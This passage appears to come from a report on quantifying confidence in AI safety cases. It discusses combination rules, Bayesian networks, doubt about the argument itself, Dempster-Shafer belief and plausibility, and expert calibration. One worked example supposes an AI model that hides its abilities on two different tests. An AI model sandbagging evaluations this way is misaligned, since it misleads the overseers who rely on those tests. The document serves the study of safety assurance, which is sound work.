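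Confidence in the fragment also has an upper bound, because the chance that all parts are true cannot exceed the chance that the weakest one is. If nobody knows how the seven parts depend on one another, this confidence can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6. It is 0.6 if every other failure occurs only when detection is also too slow, and 0 if the failures are spread out so that at least one part always fails. A developer who reports 0.17, which is one value in this range, should explain why the parts are independent.

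The steps are probably not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. A capable team would tend to do all three well and a weak team would tend to do them badly, so success at every step is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and defended the multiplication. The later steps begin when the earlier ones have finished, so they read the figures as conditional probabilities, which anyone may multiply:

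$$P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{revise} \mid \text{detect}) \times P(\text{shut down} \mid \text{detect and revise})$$

They got 21.8% because they left out the last side-claim. Their defence works only if the experts judged each step on the assumption that the previous ones had succeeded in time. An expert who assumes that detection took less than a day has reason to think better of the team and may raise her estimate for the next step. A developer can avoid the problem by asking experts for conditional figures from the start, including for the side-claims.

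### Choosing a rule

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use, because both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, almost regardless of how the argument works. They now choose the calculation based on how the sub-claims relate. The table applies their main options to three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
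|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| The claim needs all three, and they are independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the previous ones (conditional figures 0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | Product of the conditional figures | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the situations (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Highest single figure | 0.9 |
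| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to as much as 45%, a factor of 150. Choosing a row is therefore itself an expert judgement, and it affects the result more than most of the judgements that go into the formula. The Reactor Safety Study team made such a choice when it placed the control-rod failure probability midway between two models.

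A weighted average can overstate confidence in a safety claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including the two together. Confidence that the system copes with each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the confidence that the system is safe in whichever one of the three situations arises. Confidence that it is safe in all three cannot be higher than 80%, and is about 68% if the parts are independent. A widely used AI model will eventually meet all the common situations, so the average is too high for most deployment claims.

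### Why careful arguments score lower

Each added part that is less than certain lowers the overall confidence, whether we multiply the confidence in each part or subtract the sum of the doubts from 1. With a hundred independent parts at 99% each, multiplying gives 37%, and subtracting the doubts gives a lower bound of 0. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough safety case, which spells out more of its assumptions, will therefore tend to look worse than a superficial one.

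Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in one broad step. A more careful author splits it into ten smaller steps, and the reviewer gives each of them 98%. The product is now 82%. To stay at 90%, she would have had to give each small step about 98.95%, and few people can reliably tell 98% from 99%. Part of the drop comes from this imprecision. But the original 90% may also have been too high, because seeing the ten steps written out may have reminded her of doubts she had overlooked in the broad step. Multiplying the probabilities does not show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

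The rules also treat every part as essential. If detection took three days and revision only two, the developer could still meet the seven-day limit, even though the claim that detection takes one day would be false. The product and the range from 0 to 0.6 describe the chance that all seven parts are true, and the chance that the seven-day claim is true could be higher.

Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by a factor when an argument takes many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare, and they want at least a written justification. Without some correction, a developer could reach a required score by merging steps, which would make the argument harder to check.

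### Separate lines of argument

Additional evidence raises confidence in a claim when it supports that claim in a different way. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both methods fail is $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

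They then multiply the combined 99.5% by their confidence in a side-claim that the two lines are diverse enough. At 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But this calculation is too pessimistic if the only doubt is whether the lines overlap. In that case, static analysis at worst adds nothing, and the 95% from testing remains. Weighting the two outcomes gives $0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% \approx 99\%$.

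A shared cause can still cancel most of the gain. Suppose two different methods of testing an AI model leave doubts of 5% and 10%, and that four percentage points of each come from the same possibility, that the model hides its abilities in both. If the other doubts are independent, the chance that both lines fail is

$$0.04 + 0.96 \times \frac{0.01}{0.96} \times \frac{0.06}{0.96} \approx 0.041$$

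The second method has raised confidence from 95% to only 95.9%. Even if the two methods shared just one percentage point of doubt, the total doubt would be about 1.4%, nearly three times the 0.5% that independence implies. This is the common-cause problem from reactor safety. Shared doubt lowers confidence here, whereas in the seven-day example a shared team made success on every step more likely. A developer who assumes independence throughout will tend to be too pessimistic about steps that must all succeed and too optimistic about lines of argument that back each other up.

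The same reasoning applies to individual pieces of evidence. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in a claim after one test. The model would get a reassuring result on a second test with probability 95% if the claim is true and, because the second test has the same blind spots as the first, 85% if it is false. Her overall probability of seeing that result is then $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.93$. Under a rule that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0, seeing it multiplies her confidence by $0.95/0.93$, which raises it only to 82%. If a false claim would produce the result 30% of the time, her confidence would rise to 93%.

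Nobody has a good way to measure this kind of independence in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the related case of running two differently built systems side by side and comparing the results. They have little doubt that this improves reliability, but think it is very hard to say by how much, so it probably raises safety more than it raises justified confidence.

### Bayesian networks

When dependencies are too complicated for a simple rule, analysts can model them with a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain factor and arrows showing which factors affect which others. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software then calculates how learning the value of one node should change the probabilities of the others.

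Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of testing a program against a specification. The tests rely on an oracle, the reference that decides whether each output is right. In an AI evaluation, an automatic grader serves as the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby give the specification a 99% probability of being right. If it is right, the program has a 99% probability of being correct and the oracle 95%. If it is wrong, these probabilities fall to 50% and 2%. They also give the probability that the program passes the tests for each combination of a correct or incorrect program and a good or bad oracle.

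Bloomfield and Rushby report 99.5% confidence in a program that has passed its tests, but confidence was already 98.5% before testing. By their calculation, an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely for a correct program as for an incorrect one. Their last table, as printed, allows at most 30%, so these results only illustrate the method. Varying the values in the network shows that the oracle is the weak point. They then add a node for how testable the specification is. If the developer tests only when testability is high, the chance that an incorrect program passes drops to 13%, and confidence after a pass rises to 99.85%.

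Experts have to supply many probabilities for a network. This small example needs nine with four nodes and thirteen with five. Each extra yes-or-no influence doubles the size of a node's table, and describing every possible dependence among the seven parts of the seven-day claim would take 127 numbers instead of seven. Analysts reduce the number by leaving out arrows, but each missing arrow assumes that one thing does not directly affect another. Experts also have to answer unfamiliar questions, such as how likely the oracle is to be correct if the specification is wrong but easy to test.

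She also has to help draw the diagram, because software cannot derive the network from the safety argument. The argument records which claims support which, but not what might make several of them fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use networks only for steps with complex dependencies. They admit that the figures in their example were "plucked from the air" and think the main benefit is having to consider the dependencies.

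Of the 19 practitioners whose views on quantitative methods Barrett and colleagues cite, only one had a positive opinion. That practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities. The interviews come from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). Interviewees also said it is hard to reassess confidence after the argument changes. AI developers would often face this problem, because a new model can change many entries in a network at once.

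### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used belief functions or similar theories, which let an expert leave part of her belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway often took the example a method's inventors had given, changed some of the inputs, and checked whether the answer still made sense. Bloomfield and Rushby report that every method produced implausible results for some inputs, and they respond to the main counterexamples.

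One counterexample has twenty sub-claims, of which nineteen are very likely true and one is very doubtful. Most methods still give high confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their own new calculations can do this too, but reply that Assurance 2.0 would have rejected the argument at the logical check, because nobody would have accepted the doubtful sub-claim as true. This answers the extreme case, and the check would presumably also rule out the seven-day example, where confidence in detection is only 0.6. But someone has to decide how much confidence is enough to count a claim as true, and a sub-claim at 80% might be accepted and its remaining doubt then hidden by averaging.

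Another counterexample shows that the average depends on how an author divides up an argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived. They say that arguments of this type divide naturally, and that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true of a careful assessor, but it does not protect a reader from a developer who chooses the division with the highest average.

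The most damaging example involves a published Bayesian method. In the example, the claim that a system was safe depended on two hazards having been eliminated and on the list of hazards being complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is convincing in this case. They multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so their result would fall from 89.9% to almost nothing, as it should. They attribute the Bayesian method's result to its use of one standard network for every argument.

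Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is harder to answer. According to Barrett and colleagues, the two found that inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them through controlled experiments or historical records, and concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method avoids the known counterexamples, but they also support it with worked examples. Nobody has shown that systems whose arguments score 95% are safe more often than systems whose arguments score 80%.

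According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values calculated for an argument's top claim. They recommend using the figures only to compare versions of an argument and to decide where more work would help. In their short guide to Assurance 2.0, reprinted in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby call the available ways of calculating confidence "fairly weak". Barrett and colleagues themselves propose ranking defeaters partly by their effect on the result.

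They also intend the calculations mainly for less critical systems, where a developer can reasonably accept lower confidence to save effort. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought cyber misuse still belonged in that category because models then had limited abilities. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, the same advice would rule out using the score to decide on deployment. A developer can fairly use the score to compare two versions of an argument that differ in one piece of evidence. But if one version has twenty parts and the other sixty, the shorter one may score higher only because its author wrote down fewer doubts.

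## Doubt about the argument itself, and ways to express ignorance

Combining the doubts recorded in a safety case leaves out the ones nobody wrote down. The author may have misunderstood the system, missed a hazard, or made an arithmetic error that every reviewer overlooked. A calculation inside the safety case cannot fully allow for such errors, because the calculation may itself contain one.

### A stated risk assumes a sound argument

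Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report gives $P(X \mid A)$, but a decision-maker needs $P(X)$:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change that total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke in Oxford of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Even a one-in-a-billion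 chance that the reasoning behind such a number was wrong would matter far more than the number itself.

Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never are. They separate three ways to fail. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another metric. The model may leave something out, as in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. With $T$, $M$ and $C$ for an adequate theory,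 an adequate model and a correct calculation,

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider at CERN, but they also examine a safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven. That argument put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth through one exotic process at no more than two in a billion. It had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

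After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. The argument had failed but its conclusion held up, which is good evidence that $P(\neg A)$ is not tiny but no reason to think $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is large. Ord and colleagues call $P(X \mid \neg A)$ the hardest quantity to estimate. It is roughly the risk a well-informed person would assign if the report's argument were no help. That risk may be very low for a collider, but it is likely to be higher for an AI model that criminals are actively trying to misuse.

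Doubt about an argument could lower a stated risk of 40% as easily as raise it, but a stated risk below one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues also allow for doubt about their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. The first argument in a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was that any black holes would decay at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. The third was that if black holes that were stable and neutral could swallow the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that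 astronomers can still see.

### The worst case that partial confidence allows

Safety engineers ran into a similar problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant licensed in the 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the rest of the plant showed that one in 1,000 would do, and the regulator accepted that figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that the reasoning at one stage was that, since people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

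Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had worked out how much confidence this requires. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and says nothing about the other 5%. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit her statement put the 95% at exactly one in 10,000 and the 5% on a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is then

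$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.0501$$

With doubt $x$ and claimed limit $y$, the general bound is $x + y - xy$, which is the formula of Ord and colleagues with $P(X \mid \neg A)$ set to 1. For the expert's claim, the bound is about 500 times the claimed limit, and a stricter limit at the same confidence would barely lower the bound. To reach a bound of one in 1,000, she would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of one in 10,000. To reach one in 100,000, she would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stricter limit, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt anyone would believe such a claim.

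Failure-free trials lower the bound quickly, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. After $n$ successes, the worst remaining possibility is a system with a failure rate of about $1/(n+1)$, bad enough to matter but good enough to have had a fair chance of passing. The method of Bishop and colleagues gives these results for the example:

| Trials without a failure | Highest possible expected failure probability |
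|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0501 |
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.00029 |
| 1,000 | 0.00012 |

For small doubts and modest numbers of trials, the bound is close to $y + x/(2.7n)$. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would need about 3,500 trials without a failure to reach the figure the expert reaches after 100. Her 95% confidence, if justified, therefore replaces about 3,400 trials.

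The trials must resemble real use, and the tester must notice every failure. Both conditions are hard to meet when an AI safeguard is under attack. If the claim is about the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each trial takes a year, and ten years without one lower the bound only to about one in 500. That bound also assumes that the model and its attackers stay the same throughout.

No number of trials brings the bound below $y$ unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think she could reasonably do this for a very simple program with a formal proof, but a large language model is not such a program.

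The developer can also lower the bound by limiting how bad things can be if the main claim is false. If the developer can show that the failure rate is at most 100 times the claimed limit even in that case, the bound falls from 0.0501 to about 0.0006 without any trials. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such an assumption but warn that it is harder to defend. It needs its own evidence, such as evidence that a separate safeguard would still work.

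The expert could also say more about her remaining 5% of doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge a safety system. Three doubters gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, and their expected failure probability was also about 0.01. With 90% confidence, the worst-case formula would have allowed an expected value as high as 0.109. Their fuller answers reduced that figure about tenfold, but the reduction was based only on their opinions.

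### Distributions, intervals, belief and plausibility

An expert gives much more information by stating a full distribution over the failure probability than by saying only that she is 95% confident it is below some limit. If the limit is 0.0001, the expected failure probability could be anywhere from 0.000005 to 0.0501, depending on how her belief is spread on either side of the limit. A developer could report that interval instead of choosing a number within it.

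*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) explains why an analyst might prefer this theory. In its example, a failure must have come from one of three components. An expert gives the first a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two. A conventional analysis might split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving each 0.35, which would suggest knowledge the expert doesn't have.

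Dempster-Shafer theory lets the expert assign the 0.7 to "the second or the third" without dividing it between them. The *belief* in a statement is the total weight on possibilities that guarantee it. Its *plausibility* is the total weight on possibilities compatible with it, which equals 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The second component has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7. If all the weight is on single outcomes, belief and plausibility are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

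Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends using measures of belief and plausibility for AI catastrophes, where ignorance matters more than chance. He illustrates them with a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might all have stars too. If asked for a probability, the observer might answer 1/3, based on the faces seen so far.

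Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen ($C$), certainty that it will not ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He converts a triplet into a probability with

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Two experts with the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would then both report a 25% probability of catastrophe. The first has no ignorance, so belief and plausibility are both 0.25. The second has hardly any evidence either way, so belief is 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker advised by the first expert should weigh the 25% risk now, since more research would add little. With only the second expert's estimate, the policymaker has good reason to fund research first if the decision can wait.

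Under the same method, an expert who says 0.1% and one who says 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Their triplets would be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. Lohn does not claim that real sceptics and worriers differ only in this way, and the reasons they give suggest that their beliefs differ too.

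Lohn's conversion formula is a weak point, however, because it ignores the ignorance component, $I$. An expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], therefore gets a probability of 1. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give her about 50%. It would also give about 50% for Lohn's ignorant expert, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], who would then no longer report the same number as the better-informed expert. Lohn is right that experts with very different amounts of knowledge can both report 25%, but his example works only if the ignorant expert uses his formula to form her probability. An analyst should ask for the components directly, as Lohn recommends, rather than infer them from a stated probability.

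### When experts contradict each other

Combining several experts' judgements is harder. Dempster's rule, the theory's original method, multiplies the weights that two sources give to compatible possibilities, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a counterexample, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a weight of $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. Rescaling raises this weight to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

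The mathematician Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the rule is sound and the example describes the situation badly. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, so if both are right, only a tumour remains. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis 0.1%, subtracted from their own preferred diagnosis, the rule puts the tumour at about 5%, and meningitis and concussion at about 48% each. *Zadeh Example*, a worked solution in the documentation of a statistics package, assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and gets a similar answer with the tumour at 1%. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original. That is correct, but few experts who say zero mean it literally, and ordinary Bayesian multiplication of the original numbers would also make the tumour certain. In practice, experts' answers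 should not include zeros.

Yager's rule instead treats the contradictory combinations as ignorance. It gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and leaves the other 0.9999 undecided. This is more cautious, but the tumour's plausibility is now 1, so the result loses the one thing the doctors agreed on, that a tumour is unlikely.

The choice of rule also matters for experts on AI. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while Yager's gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that it is an important shortcoming that the results vary this much.

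The combined figure of 4.2% is well below the experts' own estimates of 15% and 20% because Dempster's rule treats each estimate as independent evidence against a catastrophe, relative to an even chance. If both experts instead started at 10% and then learned different things that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, combining what they learned by Bayes' theorem would give about 28%. The triplets do not record where the experts started or whether they read the same studies. If they read the same studies, their evidence is not independent, and Lohn suggests a form of averaging instead.

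### Whether a distribution would be enough

A Bayesian can reply that probability already separates knowledge from ignorance, if the expert gives a full distribution. In the die example, the true chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many of the unseen faces have one. If each unseen face has a one-in-three chance of having a star, the probabilities of these values are about 30%, 44%, 22% and 4%, and their average is 1/3. The lowest and highest values, 1/6 and 4/6, are Lohn's belief and plausibility. Unlike the interval between them, the distribution also shows that the highest value is unlikely.

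A distribution also shows how much new evidence would change an expert's estimate, which an average alone does not. Suppose two experts both give a 25% chance that a type of attack will get past a safeguard. The first expert's distribution is equivalent to having seen 25 attacks succeed and 75 fail, and the second's is equivalent to having seen a quarter of a success and three-quarters of a failure. If the next attack succeeds, the first expert's estimate rises to 25.7% and the second's to 62.5%.

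Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. In the die example, the one-in-three chance for each unseen face is an assumption, and a suspicious observer might think that whoever hid those faces had a reason. Bishop and colleagues are committed to probability, but they similarly concede that experts can rarely describe their whole distribution and find it hard to give even one or two points on it. Their worst-case bound is still a statement about probabilities, but it uses the little that an expert can say and assumes the worst about everything else.

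The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. An expert who has reasons for the shape of her distribution should give the distribution, because an interval would discard information, but an interval is more honest if she has no such reasons. Belief and plausibility are most useful as questions, such as how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it. Lohn expects the answers to be no easier to get right than probabilities, and they could be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Nobody has tested this for AI catastrophes, and Lohn hopes there will never be enough of them to test it.

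### Acting on an interval

A developer still has to decide whether to deploy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses how society should assess extreme risks, points out that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and the decision-maker has to work with such probabilities.

Sometimes the interval is enough to decide whether to deploy. Suppose deployment is worthwhile only if the expected failure probability is below 10%. The expert who was 95% confident gave an interval of 0.000005 to 0.0501, which lies entirely below that limit, so the developer can deploy. If the limit is 1%, it falls inside the interval, and the interval is not enough to decide. A hundred representative trials without a failure would lower the top end to 0.00029, and the developer could then deploy.

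For an AI catastrophe, such trials may be impossible. An interval from 0.001 to 0.997 includes almost any limit anyone would propose. A decision-maker who uses the upper bound, the plausibility, would forbid nearly every unfamiliar technology, since ignorance alone makes disaster plausible. Using the lower bound, the belief, would mean allowing nearly everything until strong evidence of danger arrived, which could be too late. Taking the midpoint splits the ignorance evenly and returns the decision-maker to a single probability, 0.499.

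Which rule to use depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with what would be lost by waiting, which is a question of values. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the interval can choose one that gives the answer they want. Whoever has the authority to accept the risk should therefore choose the rule before the experts report.

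## Experiments on how accurate experts are, and on how to ask them

Even a decision rule chosen in advance depends on the numbers that experts put into it. Researchers can test whether people are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often events occur. They usually ask a person for a range that he or she is 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the number of students at a university, and compare it with the true value. A well-calibrated person's ranges will contain the true value about 90% of the time.

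### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that in earlier studies, people's 90% intervals typically contained the truth only 30% to 60% of the time. Many of those studies asked students about things they knew little about, so McKenzie and colleagues tested whether knowledge helps. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group served as experts on one half and novices on the other. The instructions told everyone to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the truth, but about 24 did.

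When the answer was a percentage, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experts' intervals were centred closer to the true values, but they were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. When the answer was a quantity, experts did somewhat better, at 43% to novices' 36%.

The participants did not estimate such figures for a living, but people who do can be just as overconfident. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of professional currency forecasters whose 90% intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead contained the actual rate 40% to 56% of the time. Auditors did much better in another study, where 93% of their 98% intervals contained the true account balance. They had received detailed training in probability and could revise their answers, so the result may not have come from their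 knowledge of auditing. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 expert intervals from professional risk studies and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions, so no standard correction would suit every panel.

Some people doubt that narrow intervals show a failure of reasoning. One suggestion, in the discussion under the forum post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, is that people give narrower intervals than they believe in because narrow ones are more useful in everyday life. A buyer learns more from "this house will sell for \$480,000 to \$520,000" than from "\$200,000 to \$800,000", even if the price turns out to be \$525,000. This may well explain part of the effect, but it would not help the reader of a safety case, who takes a 90% interval to have a 90% chance of containing the truth. McKenzie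 and colleagues asked 136 other students how often the experts' intervals would contain the truth, and the students expected 75%.

### What training and feedback change

The best results come from a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence services' research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions about world events. The volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training together with teamwork reduced it to 1%.

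The training taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. Earlier programmes had been less successful. One gave people 45 minutes of instruction followed by 22 one-hour practice sessions, but the benefits faded and hardly carried over to other tasks.

The difference between 3% and the very large errors in the interval studies should not be attributed to training alone. The tournament asked for the probability of a defined event, which may be easier than constructing a range from nothing. Forecasters could also update as news came in, and the questions were resolved soon enough for them to see how they had done. There is good evidence that training and teamwork helped, because Moore and colleagues varied both experimentally. But an expert judging the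 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe could receive the same training and still would not get feedback on their estimates.

### Cooke's classical model

If experts differ in calibration, an analyst might give more weight to the better ones. Experts' ratings of one another are not much help in finding them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which these ratings tracked years of experience and publications, but not actual performance. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", from the 1980s, the analyst tests the experts instead.

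The analyst mixes the questions of interest with seed questions, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or soon will. For every question each expert gives three values: one she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ seed questions the analyst counts the share $s_i$ of true values that landed in each bin. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least this badly:

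$$\text{Cal} = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how the sum on the right varies by chance. With ten seed questions, an expert with one true value below her range, four in each middle bin and one above scores 0.83. An expert with three below, two in each middle bin and three above scores 0.002. Her 90% intervals contained four of the ten true values, a hit rate like that of McKenzie's participants. A consistent bias also lowers the score. If nine true values fall inside the range but all ten lie above the expert's middle estimate, she scores only 0.003.

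An expert could protect her calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score. It measures how concentrated her distributions are compared with a flat one that covers every expert's answers. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, which sets out the formulas, doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the interval. An expert's weight is the product of her two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off:

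$$w = \text{Cal} \times \text{Inf} \quad \text{if } \text{Cal} \ge \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The analyst tries different values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one whose weighted combination scores best on the seed questions. The cut-off also ensures that, over many questions, an expert gets the highest expected score by stating what she believes. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving precise answers.

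In one application, nine specialists estimated how much species brought in by ships had cost the Great Lakes region. The 13 seed questions used to score them asked for figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006. Calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and two of the nine specialists received any weight. The weighted panel scored 0.93 for calibration and the equally weighted one 0.04, although their middle estimates of the damage were similar.

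Most experts score low. In 33 professional studies between 2006 and 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, the level above which a statistician would conventionally not reject their stated probabilities. By 2020 the count was 140 of 530. In about a fifth of the 33 studies no expert passed, so weighting the experts could not pick out a good judge on those panels.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

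The Great Lakes comparison favours performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Tested this way, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the combination on others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports this test for every possible split with 80% of the questions used to set the weights and 20% used to test them. Performance weights won in 26 of the same 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in 1,000. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extends the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

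Earlier tests had disagreed. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, predicted its answer using weights based on the rest, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Two later analyses applied the same approach to more studies, and only one found a significant advantage for performance weights.

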